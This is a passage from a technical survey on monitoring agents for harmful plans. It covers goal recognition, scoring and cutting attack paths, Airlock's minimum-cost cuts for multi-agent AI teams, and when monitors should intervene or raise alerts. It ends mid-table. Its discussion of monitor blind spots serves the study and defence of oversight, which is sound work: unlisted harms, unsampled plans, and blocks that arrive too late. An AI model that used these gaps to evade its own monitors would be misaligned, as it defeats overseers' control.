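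For comparison, the team ran three goal recognizers on the same traces: Ramírez and Geffner's method with a fast planner, the same method with an optimal planner, and goal mirroring. All three started with equal priors for u and d, and the observer intervened whenever u ranked first. The table gives the range of F-scores across the three test sets and all the classifiers or recognizers. An F-score of 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

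| Problems | Graph features | Sampled plans | Goal recognizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-1 | 1 | 0.25–1 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Blocks-2 | 1 | 0.99–1 | 0.90–1 |
| EasyIPC | 0.86–1 | 0.04–1 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Ferry | 1 | 0.02–1 | 0.10–0.47 |
| Navigator | 0.72–1 | 0.60–1 | none given |

With graph features, 50 of the 60 scores were 1. The weakest results came from the decision tree on Navigator.

On Navigator the recognizers never raised an alarm. Weerawardhana and colleagues attribute the poor results to many false positives as well as misses in the main text, but their note under the results gives true-negative and false-negative rates of 100% each, which means there were no false positives. The pit example also gives reason to expect no alarms, because u never looks more likely than d. On Blocks-2, where u and d are far apart and the harm develops over many steps, the recognizers did about as well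 as the classifiers.

The selected features help to explain the erratic results on the sampled plans. On Blocks-1, nearest neighbour used causal link distance and scored 1, while the other three classifiers used the landmark score and got 0.25. On EasyIPC, nearest neighbour again used causal link distance but scored about 0.05, while naive Bayes and the decision tree used the landmark score and got 1. Neither feature worked well in both domains, so someone setting up an observer for a new domain would need labelled examples from that domain to know which one to use.

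Computing the graph features took about 60 milliseconds per decision in the blocks problems and up to 5.7 seconds in EasyIPC. Sampling took between 0.3 and 1.8 seconds, which was faster than the graph in the largest problems but roughly ten times slower in the blocks problems. The recognizers took between 35 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds. Users could tolerate a delay of several seconds before submitting a password, but not at every click.

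### How much of the gap is due to looking ahead?

The comparison favoured the classifiers in several ways, so the gap between 0.2 and 1 is not decisive. The classifiers had learned from labelled traces in the same domains, while the recognizers had no training and used a fixed rule. A fairer test would train the same four classifiers to decide when to intervene using the recognizers' cost differences.

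Training on past behaviour can supply information that planning-based goal recognition leaves out. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) describes an agent that drinks beer and later heads for the toilet. Two planning-based recognisers identified this goal only shortly before the agent reached it. Drinking beer is not a step in any efficient plan to reach a toilet, so it affected the estimate for every goal equally. Anyone who had watched people drink would have expected the agent to go to the toilet.

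Weerawardhana and colleagues state that they designed all the problem sets except Blocks-2 around pairs of u and d that are hard for existing recognizers to tell apart. The low scores confirm that goal recognition fails when a harmless plan and a harmful one overlap, but they do not estimate how often it fails.

A more basic doubt is whether Blocks-1, EasyIPC, Ferry and Navigator required a trained classifier. In all four, the right answer is Yes when the proposed action is a direct contributor, which the paper defines as an action that produces u in the current state. The observer knows u, sees the whole state and has a model in which every action has one outcome. It could therefore apply the action in its model and check whether the result contains u, which would give a perfect score with no graph and no training. The selected features support this doubt. On Blocks-1 and EasyIPC, three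 of the four classifiers used only the distance to u. On Ferry and Navigator, all four used only risk, and on the grid above, risk rises as the distance to u falls.

Blocks-2 is the only set that required the observer to notice a harm as it developed, and the recognizers scored at least 0.90 on it. So none of the five sets shows the trained classifiers beating both goal recognition and a simple one-step check. A test of the classifiers would need an indirect contributor on a path that d and u share for a long way, which describes phishing quite well. The argument for looking ahead still holds, since the one-step check also looks ahead. But the benchmark doesn't establish whether the five features can give a useful warning several steps before the harm.

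### Harms that nobody listed

All of these methods need u in advance. If the observer's list leaves out a harm, the graph contains no path that counts as unsafe, so R = 0 and δ(u) = −1, the same values as when no harm is possible. The monitor built by Wang and colleagues has the same limit, because experts must define the unsafe states before it runs. If none of their yes-or-no conditions covers a fact, that fact can affect the estimate only by chance.

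Sometimes the observer's model contains the relevant fact, but nobody has marked it as harmful. For example, an observer of the agent that configured remote login might track whether the machine accepts passwords, though nobody thought to forbid password login. The observer can then list what the agent *may* change instead of what it must not. Weerawardhana and colleagues describe a planning method by Zhang and others in which the agent treats every feature of its environment as locked unless the user has said that it may change. An observer using the same rule would flag any suffix that switches on password login or makes attacker-has-password true. It would also raise a false alarm or ask a question about each harmless change that nobody thought to permit.

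If the model leaves out the relevant fact, looking ahead cannot reveal the danger, however many suffixes the planner generates. An email model that does not represent who controls a web page will treat typing a password into the fake page as an ordinary login. The observer then has to judge the action by some other standard. The monitor built by Ning and colleagues, for example, checks whether a proposed action serves the user's instruction. It does not need a list of harms, but it lacks the guarantee that a correct model and a known u provide.

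## Which action is the best one to stop?

An observer that looks ahead may find many plans that end in harm, and it cannot sensibly stop every action in them. One chapter of Weerawardhana's dissertation is about finding the *critical trigger action*, the single action most worth stopping. The observer in that chapter knows several harmful states but not the agent's goal, so it has no safe plans to compare with the harmful ones.

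At each step, a planner called Mosaic generates up to ten plans that lead from the current state to a harmful state. Mosaic looks for plans that differ from one another, because an agent may accidentally reach the harmful state by a roundabout route that the shortest plan leaves out. The observer scores every action in these plans and raises an alarm if the action the agent is about to take has the highest score.

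### Three scores

For an action *a* and a set of harmful plans, Weerawardhana defines:

- *Certainty*, C(*a*) = (number of plans that contain *a*) / (number of plans)
- *Timeliness*, T(*a*) = the largest value, over the plans that contain *a*, of (steps left after *a*) / (steps in the plan)
- *Desirability*, D(*a*) = −(number of times *a* appears in the plans) / (total number of steps in all the plans).

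The overall score is a weighted sum,

V(*a*) = α₁C(*a*) + α₂T(*a*) + α₃D(*a*),

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

Certainty favours actions that many harmful plans share. Timeliness favours early actions, which leave time to recover. Desirability is supposed to protect the agent's freedom to do ordinary things, such as opening a browser. The observer doesn't know what the agent wants, so the formula gives a lower score to actions that appear often in harmful plans, on the assumption that they are probably everyday ones.

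That assumption is weak because the formula does not include harmless plans. An action that every attack needs and no honest task uses would get the largest deduction. Desirability also adds almost no information to certainty. If no action occurs twice in the same plan, D(*a*) is −C(*a*) divided by the average plan length, so weighting the two equally ranks the actions in the same order as certainty alone.

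### Ten plans, thirteen candidates

In the dissertation's example, the agent has taken three harmless steps, and the planner finds ten ways to continue to the harmful state:

1. a5, a8, a7
2. a5, a8, a6, a14
3. a4, a10
4. a4, a9, a16
5. a4, a9, a12, a11, a13
6. a4, a9, a11, a12, a15, a16
7. a12, a13
8. a12, a15, a16
9. a12, a15, a11, a12, a13
10. a12, a15, a11, a12, a15, a16

The ten plans have 39 steps in total. Action a12 occurs in six of the plans, a4 in four and a5 in two, so their certainties are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Action a12 is the first step of the tenth plan, with five of the six steps still to come, so its timeliness is 5/6. Action a4 is the first step of the sixth plan and also has a timeliness of 5/6. Action a5 scores highest in the second plan, where three of the four steps are still to come, so its timeliness is 3/4.

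Weerawardhana's own table has different timeliness values:

| Action | Certainty | Timeliness by the definition | Timeliness in the dissertation | Desirability in the dissertation | V with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a12 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.0 | −0.15 | 0.48 |
| a4 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| a5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| a10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.19 |

The table evidently includes the action itself among the remaining steps, so any action that starts a plan gets 1.0. It also counts a12 once per plan, although a12 appears eight times and the printed formula would give −8/39, or about −0.21. With the formulas as printed, a12 still scores highest at 0.41, followed by a4 at 0.38 and a5 at 0.30.

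The weights affect the choice more. With all the weight on certainty, the observer picks a12. With all of it on timeliness, a12, a4 and a5 tie in the dissertation's table, but only a12 and a4 tie under the printed definition. With all of it on desirability, a6, a7, a10 and a14 tie for first. Each occurs in only one plan, so stopping it would leave the other nine plans open.

### How the scores performed

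Weerawardhana tested the scores on recordings of 61 people doing everyday tasks on a simulated home computer, and on artificial action sequences from four planning domains. In the artificial sequences, some actions were irrelevant to the harmful plan, and up to three quarters of the actions were missing. For each set of weights, the table gives the percentage of irrelevant actions that the observer correctly ignored, then the percentage of actions in the harmful plan that it flagged.

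| Domain | Certainty only | Timeliness only | Desirability only | All three equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 98.6 / 19.0 | 95.2 / 37.0 | 99.0 / 9.2 | 95.4 / 46.5 |
| Grid with keys | 95.9 / 10.6 | 81.3 / 47.9 | 95.6 / 9.7 | 83.9 / 47.5 |
| Logistics | 98.5 / 18.3 | 96.1 / 24.6 | 98.4 / 15.2 | 96.2 / 27.2 |
| Grid navigation | 100 / 14.1 | 100 / 56.8 | 100 / 14.1 | 100 / 56.8 |

Certainty and desirability were best at ignoring irrelevant actions, but timeliness was much better at catching harmful ones. Ignoring irrelevant actions is easier because they rarely appear in any of the sampled harmful plans, so they rarely become candidates. An observer that never raised an alarm would also score 100% at ignoring them.

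Ranking by timeliness probably catches more because the observer flags an action only if it is the top candidate when the agent takes it. The top candidate is then an action that opens a plan, which the agent could take now. Ranking by certainty can put an action several steps away first, in which case the observer does not flag the current one.

As the formulas suggest, adding desirability to certainty made almost no difference, changing both measures by at most 0.1 percentage points in every domain. Missing observations had a much larger effect. In the grid with keys, averaged over all the weightings, the observer flagged 51% of harmful actions when it saw everything and 7% when it saw a quarter of the actions.

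The results for people look far better, but they cover only hits, because Weerawardhana could not control which irrelevant actions people took. With equal weights on certainty and timeliness, the observer flagged 95.6% of the actions in harmful plans, taking about 1.7 seconds per decision. An observer that flagged nearly every action would have done just as well on this measure.

Both sets of results also depend on a strange standard of success, under which the observer should flag *every* action in the harmful plan. An observer that stopped a seven-step plan by blocking one well-chosen action would score 14%, while one that scored 96% would interrupt people at almost every step. Weerawardhana concludes from the low benchmark scores that the three metrics are not good enough. That may be right, but it would be more useful to know how often the observer flagged at least one step that the harm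 depended on.

### Why one block is rarely enough

In the ten-plan example, stopping a12 defeats six plans. Four remain, and the shortest is a4 followed by a10.

The observer gets another chance after a4, when it samples new plans and scores them again. Suppose the planner finds the same four continuations as before: a10 by itself, and three longer ones that begin with a9. With equal weights and the dissertation's way of counting, a9 scores 0.50 and a10 scores 0.39. The observer therefore waits for a9 and lets a10 through, and a10 completes the harm. The one-step check described in the previous section would have caught a10.

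The alternative is to choose a *cut*, a set of actions that includes at least one from every harmful plan. No two of plans 1, 3 and 7 share an action, so a cut needs at least three actions. The only cuts of that size are {a4, a5, a12} and {a4, a8, a12}. The first contains every action that opens a harmful plan, so it stops the agent at the first step of any such plan. The second lets the agent take a5 and stops it at a8. An observer could also wait for the final step of each plan, but that cut has five actions (a7, a10, a13, a14 and a16), and any delay would let the plan finish.

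An observer of a live agent can treat the cut as a watch list. The observer only has to stop whichever of the three actions the agent tries, rather than disable all three in advance, so an agent that tries none of them is unaffected.

Landmarks, which the goal recognizers used as signs of progress, are one way to find cuts. Pereira and colleagues define an *action landmark* as an action that every valid plan for a goal must contain. If u has an action landmark, that action is a cut by itself, as typing the password is in the phishing example. None of the thirteen candidates above is an action landmark, because none occurs in all ten plans. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) also uses *disjunctive landmarks*, sets of facts of which at least one must become true in every plan. A cut is similarly a set of actions of which every plan must contain at least one.

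*Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023) describes a test for landmarks that can also find a cut. The program removes every action that makes a given fact true and checks whether the goal is still reachable. If it isn't, the fact is a landmark. When the goal is u and the landmark is not already true, the removed actions form a cut, which the program finds without listing any harmful plans.

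### Cuts in attack graphs

Computer security researchers have long studied cuts using *attack graphs*, which show every sequence of steps an intruder can take to reach a harmful state, such as having administrator rights on a database server. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, generate these graphs automatically from a model of the network. The graphs grow quickly. An example with four target machines and eight kinds of attack has 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

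Jha and colleagues call a set of attack steps *critical* if the intruder must use at least one of them to succeed. A proposed set is easy to check by deleting the edges for those steps and seeing whether the harmful state is still reachable. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is much harder than computing an ordinary minimum cut, which removes individual edges. One attack step may label many edges in different parts of the graph, so removing it affects many paths at once.

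Their greedy algorithm picks the step that occurs in the most remaining attacks, removes those attacks, and repeats until none is left. In the ten-plan example, it first picks a12, which also has the highest certainty. It then picks a4 and either a5 or a8, which completes one of the two smallest cuts. Choosing the action with the highest certainty therefore matches only the first of the three rounds needed. In general, the greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d* times the size of the smallest one, where *d* is the number of attacks that contain the most common step. When *d* is 6, the factor is 2.45.

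This guarantee assumes that the defender keeps going until every attack is blocked. Greedy choice can do badly when the number of blocks is fixed. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) studies a defender who may block a set number of edges, after which the attacker takes the shortest remaining path. Greedy choice is optimal if the graph is a tree, but poor if some edges worth blocking can substitute for each other. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the target, blocking only one gains nothing, so a greedy defender has no reason to block either.

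A cut is also only guaranteed to block the plans on the list used to choose it. *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026) gives an example where removing two edges closes all three listed paths from A to G but leaves open an unlisted fourth path through C, D and E. Similarly, an observer that chooses a cut from ten sampled plans may leave open a plan that wasn't sampled.

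The observer can check for missing plans by removing the actions in its cut from the model and running the planner again. If the planner finds a route to u, the observer adds that plan to the list and computes a new cut. Khubiev, Kholodov and Petrenko (2026), in *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation*, use a loop of this kind to choose software patches within a budget, with a shortest-path algorithm to search for attacks that the current patches miss. *SPEAR* (2025) similarly treats protecting a network as making the attacker's planning problem unsolvable, or at least making its easiest solution harder.

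Khubiev and colleagues also tried general-purpose optimization heuristics on the patching problem. The heuristics found an optimal set of patches in 12 of 16 attempts, all on one small artificial network where the team could compute the exact answer. Exact search therefore looks safer for an observer with a short list of plans.

### When harmless plans need the same action

The smallest cut may not be the least disruptive. Suppose that a12 is opening a web browser, which the agent needs for most of its work. If blocking a12 causes *c* units of disruption and blocking any other action causes 1, each of the three-action cuts causes *c* + 2. The set {a5, a10, a13, a16} also stops all ten plans and causes 4. If *c* is greater than 2, the observer should prefer these four actions. However, this means intervening later, because three of the four are the final steps of their plans.

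These costs do what desirability was meant to do, but setting them requires knowledge of the agent's ordinary work. In network security, Islam's *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs* measures cost as lost availability or administrative effort. *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs*, by Noel, Jajodia and colleagues, selects which of the network's initial conditions to change instead of which of the attacker's steps to block. That suits a defender who can change settings beforehand, but an observer of a live agent can often intervene only on the agent's next action.

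Often nobody has recorded what blocking each action would disrupt. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls accounts and permissions in most large companies. Security tools recommend permissions to remove, but some are essential to somebody's job, so IT staff must review every recommendation.

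Ngo's software wizard shows the administrator one complete attack path at a time and asks which permission on it to remove. It repeats this until no path is left or it reaches its question limit. To plan the questions, the wizard gives each permission a confidence score for how safely the company could do without it, and treats the administrator's chance of choosing a permission as proportional to its score. If the scores on a path add up to 1, a permission with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being chosen. Finding the order that needs the fewest questions on average is intractable in general, so Ngo uses a heuristic for large networks.

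Earlier tools had the administrator decide on one permission at a time, and a cautious administrator could keep so many that an attack path survived. Asking about whole paths guarantees a cut if the wizard can ask enough questions, but only because the administrator must give up a permission on every path, even one where every permission is essential. In the ten-plan example, the equivalent question for plan 3 would be whether the agent can do without a4 or a10, and it may need both.

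### Cutting while the agents are running

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) applies minimum-cost cuts to teams of AI agents that are already at work. When an alarm identifies a faulty output, the system traces which agents have read it and which actions they could still take. It then looks for the set of controls that separates the affected agents from every protected action while interrupting the least healthy work. The controls include pausing a task, holding a message and withdrawing a permission. The system's estimate of interrupted work includes future requests to a long-running service but excludes work that the fault has already reached. The general problem is NP-hard, but one standard network-flow calculation solves it if each control acts at a single point and the controls nest inside one another.

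In one test, a planning agent gave a household assistant a corrupted schedule. The assistant answered questions and switched a lamp, while a separate automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. An alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, and the table shows what happened next, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Faulty answers to users | Healthy automation commands |
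|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the corrupted schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the whole team behind the fault | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Pause everything the fault has reached | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimum-cost cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule was useless because the assistant had already read it. The cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to command devices, which protected the lamp and did not affect the automation agent. It also let nearly all the faulty answers through, because the team had classed answers as harmless. If wrong answers matter, stopping the assistant's team was the better response here. The cut is more useful when a fault has spread widely through agents that are also doing healthy work. In such cases, it preserved 46 percentage points more of that work than pausing everything the fault had reached.

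Zhan and colleagues also add a condition that the ten-plan example leaves out, which is that a block must arrive before the action it is meant to stop. Their system counts a control as part of the cut only if

current time + 50 milliseconds + expected delay < the earliest time the action could happen.

The expected delay is normally 400 milliseconds, but commands to the busiest machine sometimes took about 2.3 seconds. A cut that would be adequate at the expected delay could therefore come too late. To handle this, the system holds everything at the edge of the affected area until it confirms that the chosen blocks are in place, then releases the work it did not need to stop.

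## How long should the observer wait?

An observer that has identified a dangerous action can often let the agent continue for a while before intervening. The next step may show that the agent is doing something harmless, so no interruption is needed, but it may also be irreversible. Planning researchers have written much more about recognizing goals than about when to intervene, and Shen, Hu and Zhang, in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, describe the question of when and how to assist as underexplored.

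### The price of one more step

Suppose that the observer can warn the agent once, at a cost of *w*, and that the warning always works. If the harm happens, it costs *f*. Let P be the probability that the agent is on a harmful course. The observer also needs two facts about the next step:

- *q*, the chance that an agent on a harmful course makes the harm unavoidable with that step
- *v*, the chance that an agent on a harmless course makes this plain with that step.

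Warning now costs *w*. The alternative is to wait one step and then warn, unless the agent has turned out to be harmless or it is already too late. The expected cost of waiting is

P[*qf* + (1 − *q*)*w*] + (1 − P)(1 − *v*)*w*.

This is greater than *w* when

P*q*(*f* − *w*) > (1 − P)*vw*.

The left side is the extra loss expected from the delay, and the right side is the expected reduction in false alarms. The observer should warn when the left side is larger.

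If a harmless agent always shows that it is harmless at the next step (*v* = 1), the observer should warn when P > 1 / (1 + *q*(*f*/*w* − 1)). The table gives this threshold.

| Chance that the next step is irreversible (*q*) | Harm costs 2 warnings | Harm costs 10 warnings | Harm costs 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

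If the harm is 100 times as bad as a warning, the next step is irreversible with probability 0.05, and *v* is 1, the observer should warn once P exceeds about 0.17. If *v* is 0.1, the threshold drops to about 0.02 because waiting rarely prevents a false alarm.

When *q* is zero, the observer loses nothing by waiting, however high P is. In the phishing case, *q* is zero at the link if the observer can block the password later, but not if it can only ask a question and would get the answer too late.

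The formula favours early warnings because it assumes that the observer will warn at the next step unless the agent has cleared itself. A real observer could wait again if that led to a smaller loss, so the true loss from waiting is never higher than the formula's figure. An observer that uses the formula with the right numbers therefore never warns later than the best possible policy would.

### When certainty comes too late

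A simpler policy is to warn once P passes a fixed level, such as 0.8. For example, the walker crosses the grid from W1 to Z3 and cannot see the pit at Y3. Suppose all ten shortest routes are equally likely, and the penalty is 100 for a fall and 1 for a warning.

Six of the ten routes run through the pit. Three of those pass through X3, where the only way forward is into the pit, so P reaches 1 a step before the walker falls. The other three pass through Y2, where the walker is just as likely to go on to Z2, so P is only 0.5 there and doesn't reach 1 until the walker has fallen.

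| Policy | Falls in ten walks | Warnings in ten walks | Average cost per walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Warn once P exceeds 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 30.3 |
| Warn at the start | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Warn when the next step could be into the pit | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

Lowering the level does not produce the last row, because a level low enough to catch the walker at Y2 also triggers a warning at the start, where P is 0.6 and no available step is dangerous. P measures how likely the harm is, but the observer also needs to know how soon it could become unavoidable.

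The best policy here saves only 0.1 per walk compared with warning everyone at the start, because just one route in ten can be identified as harmless before it comes next to the pit. Waiting helps more when harmless and harmful plans diverge early.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Proactive Service Agents*. Staying silent has value because the observer can keep watching and act later. Their ideal policy intervenes the first time the best available intervention is worth more than silence. A fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to match that policy only if the advantage of intervening rises with the probability and everything else stays the same. The pit example doesn't meet that condition, because the walker's position changes at every step, which changes the danger of the next step.

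### A kitchen with a one-way door

Caglar and Sreedharan (2024), in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*, designed an assistant for people who have mistaken beliefs about their task. In their main example, a person wants to switch on an oven. A wall separates two ovens, and the person starts on the left side. The door in the wall only lets people through from left to right. Somebody has just spilled oil on the paths to the right-hand oven. The assistant's sensors detect the oil, but the person doesn't know about it.

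The assistant considers a failing plan more likely than a successful one only after the fourth step, when the person has gone through the door. A warning then prevents a fall but leaves the person shut in a room with an oven they can't reach, so the assistant should speak when the person gets to the door.

To estimate P, Caglar and Sreedharan turn the chance of failure into a goal recognition problem. They build a combined planning model as follows:

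1. Make two copies of every fact, one for what the person believes and one for what is true.
2. Add a fact called plan_fail, which starts out false.
3. Let the person take any action whose preconditions hold in the believed copy, and update that copy.
4. If the action's true preconditions also hold and nothing has failed yet, update the true copy as well. If they do not hold, make plan_fail true.

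A plan that crosses the oil makes plan_fail true, even though the person believes the plan ends with a lit oven. The assistant compares two goals that share an outcome the person regards as success, with plan_fail true in the first and false in the second. Ramírez and Geffner's method gives each goal a probability, and P is the probability of the first.

This answers the objection that nobody aims at an accident. The person wants the same thing under both hypotheses, so the observer doesn't have to suppose that they might want to slip on oil. However, the method can't distinguish the walker's safe routes from the fatal ones, so with equal priors P stays at 0.5 all the way to the pit. An observer that also considers the next step can still act at Y2, where *q* is 1.

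Caglar and Sreedharan's assistant intervenes by correcting the person's beliefs. To avoid giving irrelevant detail, it searches for the smallest set of corrections that leaves the person with no failing plan. Each step the person takes rules out some of the ways to fail, so this set can shrink but never grow. Waiting can therefore shorten the message. In tests on three planning domains, the message became shorter in two and stayed the same length in the third.

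### The one-step rule and its guarantee

The choice between speaking and waiting is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a model of decisions in which part of the current state, here the person's plan, is hidden. At each step the assistant either does nothing or gives the corrections. Giving the corrections carries a small penalty, and failure carries a much larger one. Failure includes every state from which the person can no longer reach the goal, so going through the door counts as a failure even before anyone slips.

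An exact solution is often out of reach, and even finding all the dead ends is expensive. Caglar and Sreedharan therefore look one step ahead and estimate the cost of doing nothing as

P × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*) C(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. C(*s*′) is the cost of failure if *s*′ is a failure, and otherwise the cost of informing. The assistant speaks when this estimate exceeds the cost of informing now. In the earlier notation, the condition is P[*qf* + (1 − *q*)*w*] > *w*, which is the basic rule with *v* = 1.

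At the kitchen door, the next step in any plan for the right-hand oven is to go through the door, so *q* is 1. If failure is 100 times as bad as informing, the assistant speaks there whenever P is above 0.01.

Caglar and Sreedharan state that the estimate never falls below the true cost of doing nothing. If so, the assistant never informs the person later than the optimal policy would. They only sketch a proof, and the sketch has a gap. The estimate assigns zero cost to the case in which the plan is harmless, as if the next step always revealed that it was harmless.

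Suppose that P is 0.5, failure costs 100 and informing costs 1. If the plan is a failing one, the next step is fatal with probability 0.001 and the one after that is certainly fatal. The next step gives no new evidence about which plan the person has. The rule estimates the cost of waiting as

0.5 × (0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 1) ≈ 0.55,

so the assistant waits. But one step later it still doesn't know whether the plan is harmless, and it has to inform the person either way. This adds 0.5 × 1, so waiting really costs about 1.05 (without discounting later costs), and the optimal policy informs the person at once.

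The sketch uses a standard approximation called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. QMDP can therefore understate the loss from waiting, so an estimate of that loss may be higher than QMDP's and still be too low. Using the real value of *v* restores the guarantee, but someone then has to estimate *v*.

### Did the early warnings come at the right time?

Caglar and Sreedharan compared the one-step rule with a confidence rule that informs the person once failure is more likely than success. They used four standard planning domains and treated each original model as the truth. To create a mistaken person, they deleted five preconditions and delete effects at random. Five such people and five problems gave 25 combinations per domain. These are the results with an optimal planner:

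| Domain | Average step of failure | Confidence rule: average step | Confidence rule: too late, out of 5 | One-step rule: average step | One-step rule: too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rovers | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Gripper | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Zenotravel | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The confidence rule's average step comes before the average failure even in Gripper, where it was nearly always late. The two columns may count steps from different starting points.)

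With a faster planner that does not guarantee the shortest plan, the confidence rule was too late in 2.4 to 4.4 cases out of 5, and the one-step rule was again never late. But with the optimal planner, the one-step rule took between 77 seconds and 30 minutes on average to compute, depending on the domain, which is too slow for monitoring a real kitchen. The confidence rule took 3 to 17 seconds.

The early interventions do not fit the rule as printed. In the theory, failure costs far more than informing, but in the experiments it cost only twice as much. At that ratio, the estimated cost of waiting can exceed the cost of informing only when P is above 0.5, which is also when the confidence rule acts. The one-step rule should therefore never have acted before the confidence rule, yet it acted two to four steps earlier on average in every domain. Either the program used a different formula or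 the costs were different. A higher cost of failure would explain the pattern. In the kitchen, an assistant that followed the printed rule at a ratio of 2 would let the person walk through the door, because P passes 0.5 only after the person is through it.

The test also seems to have included no harmless behaviour. The paper gives an average failure step for each domain but no false alarm rate, and it mentions no run in which the person would have succeeded without help. An assistant that informed everybody before the first step would also have scored zero late interventions. The one-step rule came close to this in Zenotravel, where it intervened at step 0.5 on average. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) repeats these results and leaves to future work whether people prefer help at the beginning or just before it is too late.

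The experiment is good evidence that waiting for confidence is often too slow. It can't show that the one-step rule picks a good moment, because it didn't penalize speaking too soon. A fairer test would include harmless runs and add up the losses. At a ratio of 2, informing nobody leads to a smaller total loss than informing everybody once more than half of the runs are harmless. At a ratio of 100, more than 99% of the runs must be harmless.

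### Optimal stopping

Choosing the moment for a single action, with only the past to go on, is an *optimal stopping* problem. The standard solution works backwards from the last step. If V*ₜ* is the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards, then

V*ₜ* = min(cost of acting at *t*, expected V*ₜ*₊₁).

The observer acts as soon as the first term is smaller than the second. The full solution needs a probability for everything the observer might see later, which is manageable for a walker with ten routes but not for a person using a computer. The basic rule shortens the calculation by replacing V*ₜ*₊₁ with the cost of a simple policy for the next step.

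The best moment to intervene also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) study an assistant that may override a chess player's move. When the assistant has only one override and doesn't know how the game will go, deciding when to use it is an optimal stopping problem. They measure the gain from an override by how well the player being helped is likely to do from the new position, because the best move for a perfect player may lead to a position that an ordinary player can't handle. In a study of 20 players and 600 games, this approach improved the results of weak and mid-level players. For strong players, it did as well as advice from a top chess engine.

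By the same reasoning, a warning at the kitchen door is worth more than one in the far room.

Several interventions are harder to time than one, because each changes the situation for the next. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that overrides the choices of an AI agent as it uses software tools. When the controller ran throughout each task, its intervention rate was 93% and the agent's overall score fell by 0.07. With a rule that limited repeated overrides, the rate was 23% and the score rose by 0.03. But the experiments did not establish that the controller does better than a fixed schedule with a similar intervention rate, so the improvement may come more from intervening less often than from choosing better moments.

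*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a busy human. For this agent, the best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. A second number determines how long it should keep searching while it waits for the reply. If asking is only a small burden, the agent should ask at once and keep searching.

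*Learn then Bet* (2026) also bases its timing on signs that accumulate during a run, such as two tool errors in a row or a failed repeat of an earlier action. A sequential betting rule uses these signs to determine when to intervene. The system can then end the run and return the best result so far, hand the remaining work to a cheaper model, or make the agent choose a different action.

### Early alerts for dialogues and AI agents

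None of this helps if the evidence arrives only at the end. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines when signs of failure appear in three collections of conversations and two of AI agents' runs. Three language models read each failed run with hindsight and rated how relevant every turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. People who rated 50 of the runs found the same pattern.

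The ratings suggest that an observer that waits for obvious evidence will often intervene when little of the run is left. Earlier warning may still have been possible, because a reader who knows the ending may pick out the mistake itself and overlook a faint sign before it.

Baidya and colleagues trained a small monitor using only the final outcome of each run. One part learns to predict failure from the conversation so far. It reacts early but makes more mistakes. A second part learns which turns tend to decide the outcome. It is more accurate but reacts much later. The monitor combines their outputs into a probability of failure.

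A separate policy, α-STOP, decides when to raise the alert. If it never raises one, that counts as a prediction of success. Its objective gives a penalty of α for a wrong prediction and (1 − α)/T for each turn that passes, where T is a typical length for a long run. With α = 0.8 and T = 20, the penalty is 0.8 for a mistake and 0.01 for a turn, so waiting another turn is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a mistake by at least 1.25 percentage points on average. A higher α favors waiting longer.

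Baidya and colleagues prove that for an ideal policy, raising α never makes the alert earlier on any run. The proof works backwards from the last turn:

1. A higher charge per turn lowers the value of continuing and leaves the value of stopping unchanged.
2. Every situation in which a patient policy would stop is therefore one in which an impatient policy would stop too.
3. On any given run, the impatient policy has stopped by the time the patient one does, if not before.

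The theorem does not cover the trained policy, which only approximates the ideal one. The trained policy still behaved much as the theorem would imply, with rank correlations between α and the time of the alert ranging from 0.94 to nearly 1 across the five collections.

The team compared methods over the whole range of trade-offs using *hypervolume*, the area covered by a method's results on a plot of accuracy against earliness, where higher is better. The plain threshold uses the same failure probability as α-STOP but alerts as soon as that probability passes a fixed level. The language model is the best of three frontier models from late 2025, which estimated the chance of failure at every turn.

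| Collection | First telling turn | Language model | Plain threshold | α-STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
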